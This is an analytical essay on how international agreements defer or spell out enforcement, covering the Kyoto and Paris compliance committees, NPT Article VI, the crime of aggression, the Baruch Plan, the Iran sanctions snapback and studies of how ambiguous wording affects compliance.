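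The parties did not decide in 2007 whether to make the consequences binding. The question remained on the agenda until the Doha conference of 2012, where the chair stated in draft conclusions that it needed no further discussion and recommended closing it (UNFCCC, *Amendment of the Kyoto Protocol in respect of procedures and mechanisms*, 2012). No amendment followed, perhaps because the committee had worked for six years without one, or because few governments still wanted binding penalties by the time Canada had shown how to escape them.

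### Article 15 of the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement left less to later decisions. Article 15 creates a committee to promote compliance and requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Negotiators left only the committee's working rules to the parties' first session. By ruling out penalties in advance, they removed the subject most likely to cause a deadlock.

The Paris Agreement entered into force sooner than expected, and the parties' first session, which was their deadline for adopting the compliance committee's rules, opened in November 2016 with the rules unwritten. The parties suspended the session instead of closing it, and resumed it in 2017 and 2018. They adopted the rules in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, meeting the deadline because the first session was still officially open two years after it began. The rules forbid the committee to act as an enforcement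 body or impose sanctions. If a country fails to submit a required climate pledge, the committee opens a case on its own initiative, but it can only discuss the matter with the government, recommend a plan and publish a finding of fact.

Deferral under Paris was brief, but it produced no penalties. Supporters argue that a punitive committee would have kept major emitters out, and Canada's departure from Kyoto is some evidence for this. Critics can answer that a state that does not intend to meet its pledge has little to fear from a committee that exists to help it.

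### Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most parties to acquire nuclear weapons but lets the five permanent members of the Security Council keep theirs for the time being. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 contained no article on disarmament. States without nuclear weapons, including Mexico, insisted on one. In the resulting Article VI, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament.

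Article VI specifies little beyond the subject, one of the five parts of a deferral clause. It addresses every party but gives no body the power to decide. Its deadline, "at an early date", is vague and applies only to ending the arms race. It has no voting rule, and the five states keep their weapons in the meantime. The clause defers disarmament rather than a penalty, but it shows what happens when a deferral depends on the states with the most to give up.

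Article III of the same treaty deferred its subject much more precisely. It required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections under agreements that they had yet to negotiate with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Talks had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreements had to take effect within 18 months of the start of talks. States that joined later had the same 18 months. The agency approved a model text in 1971. Many governments were years late, though all but a handful now have an agreement. The negotiators were clearly able to set deadlines, and they set these for the states that were giving up the option of having nuclear weapons.

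The non-nuclear parties originally had one way to put pressure on the nuclear states, which was to threaten to let the treaty expire. It was to last 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend it. In 1995, that conference extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear parties could no longer make that threat. In return for the extension, the nuclear states made political commitments, including to conclude a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. States signed the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force.

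They have also tried the courts. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament, a stronger duty than the words of Article VI suggest. In 2014, the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, brought cases against the nuclear powers for failing to meet this duty. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan proceeded. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three because it found that the Marshall Islands had not had a legal dispute with those countries when it filed, so it did not consider whether anyone had negotiated in good faith. In the British case, the judges split eight to eight and the president cast the deciding vote.

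None of the five nuclear states has disarmed, though they can point out that the world's stock of warheads has fallen from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Most of the reduction came from agreements and unilateral steps by Washington and Moscow late in the Cold War and after it, and it is hard to tell how much Article VI contributed. In 2017, states frustrated that the five had not disarmed adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

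### The crime of aggression in the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, adopted on 17 July 1998, created the International Criminal Court to try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Many delegations also wanted it to try leaders for aggression, meaning the unlawful use of force against another state. The delegations could not agree on a definition or on the Security Council's role. The Council's permanent members wanted the Court to act only after the Council had found that aggression had occurred.

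Article 5 therefore listed aggression among the Court's crimes but withheld jurisdiction over it until the parties had defined the crime and set the conditions for prosecuting it. They could do so by consensus or by a two-thirds vote of all the parties. They had no deadline, but another article required a review conference seven years after the statute entered into force. Until the parties agreed, the Court could begin work on the other three crimes but not on aggression.

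The Rome Statute entered into force in 2002. A working group open to all states, including those that had not joined the International Criminal Court, worked on a definition of the crime of aggression until 2009, and the review conference in Kampala, Uganda, adopted one by consensus in June 2010. The definition applies to people who effectively control or direct a state's political or military action, and it covers only acts that are a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter by their character, gravity and scale. "Manifest" is a vague threshold, so the parties settled only part of the deferred question and left judges to decide which violations qualify.

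The parties also deferred the Court's jurisdiction over aggression until there were thirty ratifications, another year had passed, and they had taken a further decision after 1 January 2017. They took that decision in New York in December 2017, and the jurisdiction began on 17 July 2018, exactly twenty years after the statute was adopted.

The permanent members failed to secure the Security Council sole control over prosecutions for aggression. If the Council makes no finding of aggression within six months, the prosecutor can proceed with the permission of the Court's judges. But opponents won wide exemptions. The Court cannot prosecute nationals of states outside the statute for aggression unless the Council refers the case. In 2017, Britain, France and other states insisted on a further limit, which in effect protects parties to the statute that have not ratified the amendments.

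These exemptions became important when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia is not a party to the statute and can veto a referral, so the Court could investigate war crimes in Ukraine but not the decision to invade. Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed in 2025 to create a special tribunal for aggression instead. That July, the Court's members met to consider widening its jurisdiction but failed to agree.

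### Forces for the Security Council and the pathogen annex

The UN Charter, signed in June 1945, provides for the Security Council to have troops. In Article 43, all members undertake to make armed forces available under special agreements, which are to be negotiated "as soon as possible" on the Council's initiative and then ratified. A committee of officers from the five permanent members reported in April 1947 but disagreed on basic points. For example, the Soviet Union wanted each of the five to contribute equally, while the others wanted forces of comparable value but different kinds. The talks had stalled by the middle of 1948, and no member has ever concluded such an agreement.

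Article 106 of the Charter provided for the five powers to consult one another on joint action until the agreements were in force. In practice, the Council instead authorises willing states to use their own forces, as it did against Iraq in 1990. This made the missing agreements less urgent, but it also means that the Council can enforce its decisions militarily only when some government volunteers.

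The World Health Assembly, made up of the World Health Organization's member states, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. The annex would govern how countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and how they receive the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. It is more an exchange than a penalty clause, but it would contain the terms that many developing countries care about most.

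Negotiators were to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2026 but did not finish it. They asked for an extension until May 2027 or an earlier special session, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). In September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and who would sit on an advisory group. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy organisation Third World Network, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush because so much was at stake. On 13 November 2026, the members again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

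Countries cannot sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until they have completed the annex. Because delay suspends the whole agreement, it puts the most pressure on the governments that most want the agreement. Those governments may not be the ones holding up the annex, so the incentive to finish it may be weaker than it looks.

### What the completed cases had in common

The table lists the deferred subjects by date. It splits Article 18 of the Kyoto Protocol into two entries because the parties completed the procedures but dropped the amendment.

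| Clause | What was deferred | To whom | Deadline | Default | Years taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 43 (1945) | Armed forces for the Security Council | The Council and each member | "As soon as possible" | Five powers consult on joint action | 81 so far | Never concluded |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VI (1968) | Nuclear disarmament | All parties | None | Five states keep their weapons | 58 so far | Large cuts, no disarmament |
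| Montreal Protocol, Article 8 (1987) | Non-compliance procedure | Parties' meeting | First meeting (1989) | Unused dispute procedure | 3 to interim version, 5 to final | In use |
| Kyoto Protocol, Article 18 (1997) | Non-compliance procedure | Parties' meeting | First session (2005) | Dispute procedure | 8 | Adopted by decision |
| Kyoto Protocol, Article 18 (1997) | Binding consequences | Parties' meeting, then ratification | Target of 2007, set in 2005 | Procedure of disputed legal force | Recommended for closure after 15 | No amendment |
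| Rome Statute, Article 5 (1998) | Definition of aggression and conditions for trial | States parties | Review conference seven years after entry into force | No jurisdiction over aggression | 12 to define, 20 to activate | In force, with wide exemptions |
| Paris Agreement, Article 15 (2015) | Committee's working rules | Parties' meeting | First session (2016–18) | Committee has no working rules | 3 | In use, without penalties |
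| Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Pathogen annex | World Health Assembly | May 2026, then May 2027 | Agreement not open for signature | 1.5 so far | Unfinished |

In the four completed cases, the parties had to meet on a known occasion, and that meeting had the power to decide. Officials had to prepare something for it, and the subject stayed on the agenda even when the parties missed the deadline. Article 43 and Article VI provided for no such meeting. They depended on separate agreements with the states that would have to give something up, and those states were comfortable with the default.

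The Kyoto Protocol is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Under the same article, the same parties completed what they could adopt by decision and abandoned what needed an amendment. But the amendment was meant to make the consequences binding, so governments may have dropped it because they disliked binding penalties, not because amendments are slow. Comparing Articles III and VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same weakness. Article III had a deadline and Article VI did not, but Article III also placed its burden on states without nuclear weapons.

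The parties may also have reached decisions in the other cases only because they accepted weaker enforcement. Montreal's measures are optional, the Paris committee cannot impose penalties, and the Rome amendments exempt the nationals of many states most likely to use force. More generally, parties may decide a postponed question on time because the decision places little burden on any of them.

Eight rows are too few to prove much. Excluding the Kyoto amendment and the unfinished pathogen annex, four of the remaining six cases succeeded. If the design of a clause made no difference, a feature present in four of the six would match the four successes by chance one time in 15. Someone who tested five unrelated features of this kind would have about a 29 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The Kyoto amendment also breaks the pattern, because it failed despite having both a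 responsible body and a target date from 2005.

The cases are not independent either, because later environmental negotiators borrowed from the Montreal Protocol. They are also famous, while many deferred questions in minor treaties must have been settled or forgotten with little notice. Most importantly, governments choose the wording. If they write firm deadlines only for subjects they already intend to settle, deadlines will correlate with success without causing it.

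That last possibility is still useful to a drafter, because the wording other governments will accept is then a sign of what they intend. In the chemical cap treaty, a delegation could propose: "The Commission shall adopt measures against parties in breach at its first annual meeting, by two thirds of the members voting. Until it does so, a party above the cap shall receive no deliveries." A government that accepts the date but rejects both the two-thirds vote and the halt on deliveries probably doesn't expect the meeting to agree on anything.

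## Writing enforcement out in full

Negotiators can also write the consequences of a breach into the agreement. The United States proposed this for atomic weapons in 1946, but the talks failed. The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a detailed procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Three of them used it in 2025, and the process followed its timetable exactly, but more than a year later Security Council members still disagree about whether the sanctions returned.

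### Why the Acheson-Lilienthal report left out punishment

In January 1946, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls on atomic energy. Only the United States then had atomic bombs. To prepare the American position, the Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. The board's most prominent scientist was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their plan, published that March, became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It called for an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and every plant able to make material for bombs. Governments would keep only activities that the consultants considered safe.

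International ownership would make a breach easier to detect. If only the Authority may run plants, any national plant is a breach, and inspectors don't have to work out what it is for. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so if a government seized those on its own territory, the other countries would still have theirs. The consultants wrote that a seizure would be a "clear signal of warlike intent" and that other states could then take "counter-actions" alone or together.

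They thought a violator would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, quotes a scenario that one member of the group imagined. The ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to seize a plant whose nuclear material the Authority has made unsuitable for bombs. While his scientists spend a year undoing this, the other member countries ask what has happened to their inspectors, get no satisfactory answer, and go to war with conventional weapons, targeting the plant first.

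In terms of the deterrence condition, the plan raised the chance of detection (*d*) and reduced the gain from a breach (*G*), since a violator could expect only a short lead before others attacked or built their own bombs. But it did little to make a response more certain (*r*), because that depended on governments being willing to go to war once warned.

The report does not discuss who would order such a war or how. Wu explains that the consultants considered this a political question. James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, had told them at the start that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and one consultant thought it would be presumptuous for technical advisers to comment. OSTI's *International Control*, a history published by the US Department of Energy, says instead that the consultants did not want to propose terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union.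 Both reasons may be true, and in either case the omission was deliberate.

### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the Commission. Baruch accepted most of the report but thought it gave too little security. He estimated the warning time at three months to a year and expected new technology to shorten it. He persuaded Truman to add punishment for violators and to allow no veto over it. On 14 June 1946, in the speech known as *The Baruch Plan*, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment".

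A later American memorandum listed the violations that would count as serious threats to peace:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing the Authority's property
- wilfully interfering with its work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms

This is much more exact than "serious breach", but the proposal never set a punishment for any item on the list. The Security Council would decide the response, and Baruch accepted that this might mean war. The memorandum also suggested widening the meaning of "armed attack" in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises the right of self-defence, to include some of the preparations for an atomic attack. States could then have responded without waiting for the Council.

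Baruch's position on the veto reversed earlier American policy. During the UN Charter negotiations, the United States had supported the veto because it would not let the Security Council order American forces into action without its consent. Baruch said he wanted an exception only for atomic energy. American officials argued that the exception left the Charter intact because states could accept or refuse it.

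### The argument over whether penalties added security

Baruch's team met Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups while the proposal was being prepared. Everyone in those two groups opposed penalties, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable at the time. Baruch's side objected that the report offered only a warning. Lilienthal agreed that it did, but he and Acheson replied that no plan could provide absolute security. Among military leaders, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Spaatz supported them.

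In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Baruch's colleague John Hancock recorded Oppenheimer telling them in April 1946 that he had great faith the American people would act quickly if another country broke the agreement. Hancock did not share that faith, writing that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, and the rest of the world had not prepared. He doubted that Americans would launch an atomic attack merely because a foreign government had broken the rules, and he called this "the crux of the issue before us".

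Hancock's doubt was reasonable, but it counts against Baruch's clause as well as the consultants' warning. Even when a war can be authorised by a vote without a veto, governments still have to fight it. If people would not go to war after seeing a rival seize a bomb plant, a treaty that called for punishment might not make them any more willing.

The clause could still have made punishment more likely. Governments that had publicly promised to punish a violator would have found it more embarrassing to do nothing, and a small state could no longer have counted on a powerful friend's veto. The clause would have helped least against the Soviet Union, the country that most worried Baruch's team, because punishing a great power meant a major war however the Council voted.

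### The Soviet reply and the end of the talks

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June by proposing a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. According to *Disarmament Negotiations*, a US government chronology, the stocks were to be destroyed within three months and the veto was to remain. In July, Gromyko said it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the rule that the permanent members must agree on questions of peace and security.

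The Soviet government had a practical reason to defend the veto. The Security Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes for a decision. The United States could usually get those votes, but the Soviet Union could not. Baruch's exception would have removed both countries' vetoes, but only the Soviet Union was likely to be outvoted.

Some on the American side also thought it too early to discuss enforcement. *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* advised Acheson in June that it was "unwise even to branch out to the enforcement problem now". Delegates praised Baruch's speech in public, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

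At the end of December 1946, the Commission voted on the American proposal, and the Soviet Union abstained. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. Delegates kept talking, admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and suspended the discussions in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

### Whether explicit enforcement sank the plan

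An episode in 1947 suggests that a softer line on the veto might have helped. The Soviet Union proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu, following the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, thinks the Americans could have explored what those cases were and so moved the argument from the veto to the control body's powers, a less sensitive subject. She blames Baruch's rigidity, but he had resigned that January, so his successors must share the blame. The Soviet offer also concerned the control body's own work and did not give up the veto over punishment.

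The other obstacles were at least as serious, and two of them were already in the plan before Baruch changed it. International ownership would have put foreign officials in positions of authority inside the Soviet Union, where they could have learned about its military strengths and weaknesses. According to Hancock's memorandum, Oppenheimer himself thought in April, more than two months before Baruch's speech, that the system was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system". The consultants had hoped to make control less offensive by having the Authority do research as well as policing. But it would still have needed access to Soviet territory, and its first task would have been to take control of raw materials.

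The second obstacle was the order of disarmament and controls. The United States would keep its bombs until controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them banned and destroyed first. Bechhoefer called this "perhaps the most fundamental divergence" between the two sides. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had left the timetable to negotiation, and Baruch added little detail. The Commission's majority would say only that weapons should be given up at the stage that would "clearly signify to the world" that the safeguards protected everyone.

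That formula was a deferral clause with no date. The majority wanted the Commission to determine when each stage was complete, but nobody specified the conditions under which the United States would have to give up its weapons. In July 1946, Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm, and the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll the same month. The American plan was therefore exact about what would count as a violation and vague about the main American obligation. A firm timetable would probably have reassured the Soviet Union more than a softer penalty clause, but it would have been hard for Washington to offer. Bechhoefer points out that by January 1947 the United States had sent so many soldiers home that giving up the bomb would have left it "naked".

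The third obstacle was that neither government expected much from the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They also conclude that the American administration had given up whatever hope it had by the middle of 1946. According to the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

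The claim that explicit enforcement sank the plan is therefore too strong. If Baruch had dropped the penalties and accepted the veto, the two sides would still have disagreed about foreign control of Soviet plants and who had to disarm first, and either dispute could have ended the talks. The clause did give the Soviet Union an easier argument. Bechhoefer thought it let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because they could defend the UN Charter instead of explaining their objections to control.

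### How the snapback turned the veto round

In July 2015, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto any new ones. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and lifted the UN sanctions. It dealt with the veto problem by changing the question the Council would have to vote on.

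Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the two stages of the procedure, which is usually called the *snapback*. The first takes place under the deal and the second in the Council.

1. A participant that considers another to be in "significant non-performance" refers the matter to the deal's joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
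2. If that fails, the participant may notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. Any Council member may propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody has done so after ten days, the Council's president must.
4. The Council votes on it before the 30 days run out.
5. If the resolution fails, the earlier UN sanctions apply again as they did before the deal.

Under the snapback, continuing the sanctions relief required nine votes and no veto, so the United States, Britain or France alone could end it. Russia and China kept their vetoes but could use them only against a resolution that helped Iran. Baruch had tried to abolish the veto for one subject, whereas Resolution 2231 kept it and made the return of sanctions the default.

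They also avoided the main uncertainty in Resolution 1441 by making clear that sanctions return without a further decision to impose them. But they did not define "significant non-performance". This helped the accuser, although a vague threshold usually protects the accused, because a participant only had to notify the Council of an issue that the participant "believes constitutes" significant non-performance. The Council did not need to determine that Iran was in breach, and it did not do so, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reported in 2025 that it had.

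### An early attempt and the use in 2025

The first attempt to use the snapback showed that its text, though exact about what should follow a valid notification, named nobody to decide whether a notification was valid. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and in August 2020 it notified the Council of Iranian non-performance. It argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving the deal could not change the resolution. Most Council members, including Britain and France, replied that a country that had left was no longer a participant. The Council's president took no action on the notification, and nobody put a resolution to the vote. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored this, and the next American administration withdrew the claim.

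Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany waited until 28 August 2025 to notify the Council, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, so a notification after 18 September would have left less than the full 30 days. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward a draft with a single operative paragraph to continue the sanctions relief (Iran International, *UN Security Council member states discuss snapback of Iran sanctions*, 2025). The Council rejected it on 19 September.

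Russia and China then proposed a resolution to delay the snapback. It failed by 4 votes to 9, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time. Nine members voted against Iran's position, exactly the number needed to impose sanctions under the ordinary rule. But the default mattered because Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution to impose them, and Iran would have kept its relief.

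The long wait shows the limits of an automatic response. Once a government had notified the Council, *r* in the deterrence condition was as close to certain as the text could make it. But Iran had to estimate whether anyone would send the notification, and for six years no government still in the deal sent one. The snapback restored all the UN sanctions at once, and Iran had warned in the deal that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. A participant that wanted to save the deal therefore had no suitable penalty for a modest breach. The American sanctions of 2018 had also already imposed much of the economic cost, so Iran had less to lose from the rest.

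### The objections to the snapback

Russia, China and Iran argue that the procedure never validly started or that it has since expired, but they do not claim that the Council misapplied its voting rule.

Before the vote of 19 September, Russia's representative said there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to invoke the snapback, and called the three European governments "chronic violators" (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* reports Iran's argument that these governments had no standing to use the snapback because they had failed to meet their own obligations under the deal. The text does not settle this, because it does not make a government's right to notify the Council depend on that government's own compliance. The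 Europeans can point to the absence of such a condition, but Iran can still answer that a party should not enforce a bargain it has broken.

A related argument concerns the deal's own dispute procedure, which the Europeans started in January 2020 but, according to their critics, never completed. Resolution 2231's paragraph on notifications mentions only a participant's belief, which favours the Europeans. The deal, however, puts the dispute procedure first, and no court has jurisdiction to decide how the two texts fit together.

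The argument about expiry is weaker. Russia, China and Iran say that everything under Resolution 2231 ended on 18 October 2025, but the resolution provides that this ending does not take place if the snapback has already restored the old sanctions. Whether those sanctions are in force therefore depends on whether the snapback notification was valid, not on the expiry date.

### Where matters stand

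The Security Council is still divided. On 9 September 2026, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred Iran to the Council for non-compliance with its nuclear obligations. The next day, Russia and China opposed a push to revive the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). The committee has no chair because Council members have not agreed on who should lead their committees this year, and it cannot do any work.

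A week later, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the expert panel that monitors the sanctions. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The panel already had no members. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) cites diplomats who say Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates proposed in April. Russia's ambassador called the committee "illegitimate" (Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*). Britain's ambassador replied that the sanctions remained "fully in force, binding on each and every UN member state".

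In a letter of 2 December 2026, Iran repeated its position and objected to a new report by the UN Secretary-General on Resolution 2231 (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*). Iran said he had no mandate to write one because the resolution no longer existed. The effect of the restored sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme is hard to judge because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

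### What precision bought

Putting the five questions to both texts shows that their drafters were precise about different things.

| Question | American proposal of 1946 | Snapback of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Security Council, with no veto | Any participant, for itself |
| By what standard? | A list of violations | "Significant non-performance", undefined |
| What response? | Punishment, for the Council to choose | The earlier UN sanctions |
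| Duty or permission? | Punishment was to be "sure", but needed a vote | Automatic after notification, unless the Council continues the relief |
| By when? | "Immediate", with no fixed period | Within 30 days |

The snapback provision defined a breach only vaguely but still produced a response on time. This suggests that a drafter who wants a reliable response should prioritize the default and the deadline. An exact list of violations still helps governments know what to avoid, but Baruch's list would have led to a penalty only if the Council had voted for one.

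As with the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, aiming the measure at someone else made it easier to agree on. Russia and China voted for Resolution 2231, which could restore sanctions only on Iran, would expire after ten years, and would bring back measures that both had already supported. In 1946, by contrast, the Soviet Union was itself a likely target. A reversed default could in principle be used against a permanent member, but that member would have to agree to it beforehand.

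The wording gave the three European countries what they most needed, a response that Russia and China could not veto. It did not prevent disputes about the steps before the vote, such as who counted as a participant and whether that participant had to be in compliance itself. When a clause makes every step after the trigger automatic, a government that wants to avoid the penalty has a strong reason to dispute whether the clause was validly triggered.

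In the chemical cap example, the drafters could answer some of these objections in advance: "Any party may notify the Commission that another party is above the cap. The notifying party's own compliance does not affect the notice. Deliveries to the party named stop after 30 days unless the Commission votes by two thirds to continue them." This wording would make it easy to stop deliveries with a false accusation. A safer version might require notices from three parties or a measurement by inspectors, though either would cause some delay.

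Under Resolution 2231, the sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted, but monitoring does not resume by default. The sanctions committee needs a chair whom Council members accept, and the expert panel needs a mandate that no permanent member vetoes. Russia and China could therefore keep the UN from checking who obeys the sanctions, even though they could not prevent their return. An agreement that copies the snapback should also restore the monitoring bodies automatically, with their staff and budget. Even then, each government would have to apply the sanctions through its own customs officers and banks, and Russia and China maintain that the sanctions are not in force.

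## Estimating what ambiguity costs

Comparing how often states break clear and unclear agreements does not isolate the effect of unclear wording, because states tend to use such wording for the provisions they expect to find hardest. A state may break an unclear rule because it is unclear or because it demands a lot. Researchers call this a selection problem.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

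In a hypothetical set of 200 agreements, half address easy problems and half address hard ones. Clear wording raises compliance by 10 percentage points in both groups, from 80 to 90 per cent on easy problems and from 40 to 50 per cent on hard ones. A researcher who ignores difficulty can still get very different estimates of this effect.

| Where states use clear wording | Compliance, clear | Compliance, unclear | Apparent effect of clarity |
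|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy agreements, 20 hard | 82 per cent | 48 per cent | +34 points |
| 20 easy agreements, 80 hard | 58 per cent | 72 per cent | −14 points |

We would expect the top row to describe duties, since negotiators blur the ones they dispute. The bottom row may better describe penalties. If Downs and colleagues are right that demanding agreements need stronger enforcement, states will spell out penalties mainly where the temptation to cheat is greatest, and clear penalties will seem to go with poor compliance. A simple comparison could therefore exaggerate how much unclear duties reduce compliance and hide how much unclear penalties reduce it.

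Comparing easy agreements only with other easy ones, and hard agreements only with other hard ones, gives the correct answer of 10 points in both cases. But researchers can't observe difficulty directly, so they have to rely on signs of it, such as what states were doing before the agreement or how much delegates argued over a provision.

Unclear wording also affects the count of breaches. In the chemical cap example, a government with a stock of 130 tonnes plainly breaches a limit of 100. If the treaty banned only "excessive" stocks, the same government could report that it was complying, and the vaguer treaty would have the better compliance record. A study can avoid this problem by measuring tonnes instead of counting official findings of breach.

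### A text that governments did not draft

*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) studies a text that largely avoids the selection problem. The Paris Principles of 1991 describe how a country should set up a national human rights institution, an independent agency that handles complaints or advises on laws. A handful of participants who did not represent states settled the contents in three days, with very little information. The UN General Assembly adopted the text in 1993 without weakening it. Governments therefore had almost no chance to reserve the soft wording for the parts they disliked.

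Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions of 107 countries had. The Principles recommend some safeguards firmly, with words such as "shall", and others flexibly, through vague terms, options or conditions. The list also includes safeguards that the Principles omit but some older institutions already had. The three groups were similar in how common they had been before 1991, how much the participants argued about them and how experts rated them.

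In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Linos and Pegram report that a firm recommendation raised the probability of a country adopting a safeguard from 55 to 74 per cent. With a flexible recommendation, it stayed the same or fell. Among institutions founded after 1991, a flexible recommendation did no better than leaving the safeguard out of the text.

They argue that this happens because outsiders can easily check compliance with firm recommendations, so a government that wants to look respectable concentrates on those and neglects the rest. Authoritarian states may even have cut back on the flexibly worded safeguards, though this finding is more tentative because it compares institutions from different periods and countries. Politicians also used the soft wording to justify omissions. Most Latin American institutions can hear individual complaints, but the minister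 who introduced Chile's law defended leaving this power out by arguing that the Principles did not make it indispensable.

A drafter could put these figures into the earlier calculation, which multiplied the share of states that join by the share that comply. If 40 per cent of states join a clear agreement and 74 per cent of them comply, an unclear agreement with 55 per cent compliance needs 54 per cent of states to join to have as many complying members. If unclear wording lowers compliance by only half as much, 46 per cent need to join.

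Those results are only a rough guide to enforcement clauses, because the Principles are not binding and carry no penalty. The study also records each institution's written founding rules, which might differ from what it does. In addition, "may" in the Principles lets a government decide how far to restrain itself, which it has little wish to do, whereas "may" in Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the members punish another state, which some of them will want to do.

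### Unclear pledges under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement, each government writes its own climate pledge, so it decides how much to promise and how clearly. Of the first pledges, 32 set absolute targets for emissions, 78 promised to keep emissions below a forecast level, 9 tied emissions to the size of the economy, and 35 listed only policies and actions. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* (Tørstad and Wiborg 2023) examines whether the less clear pledges promise more or less than the clear ones.

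The model separates two sources of unclear pledges. With *structural uncertainty*, a government does not know how much it can cut, while with *strategic ambiguity*, it blurs the pledge on purpose. The two affect ambition differently.

A government that fears falling short of its pledge more than it regrets promising too little will pledge less as its uncertainty grows. Tørstad and Wiborg call this *prudence*. For example, a government that expects to cut emissions by 20 per cent will pledge 20 if it is certain of the result. Suppose instead that it has equal chances of cutting them by 10 or 30 per cent, and that its loss is the square of the gap between pledge and result, tripled if it falls short. Its best pledge is then 15 per cent. If the two possible results are 15 and 25 per cent, its best pledge is 17.5. A government that fears falling short less than it regrets promising too little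 will pledge more as its uncertainty grows.

In the model, the government chooses its target first and only then decides how vague to make the pledge. For example, a government that has chosen 10 per cent might promise "10 to 20 per cent, depending on international finance", which makes the pledge look more generous than it is. If most unclear pledges were of this kind, they should look more ambitious than clear ones, but if most came from cautious governments that lacked information, they should look less ambitious.

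Tørstad and Wiborg scored the ambiguity of 148 states' climate pledges on 20 features, such as which gases they covered and whether they depended on outside help. They measured each pledge's ambition by how much the world would warm if every country did as much as the one that made it. This warming ranged from 1.2°C to more than 5.1°C. In the simplest version of their index, each extra point of ambiguity was associated with about 0.07°C more warming.

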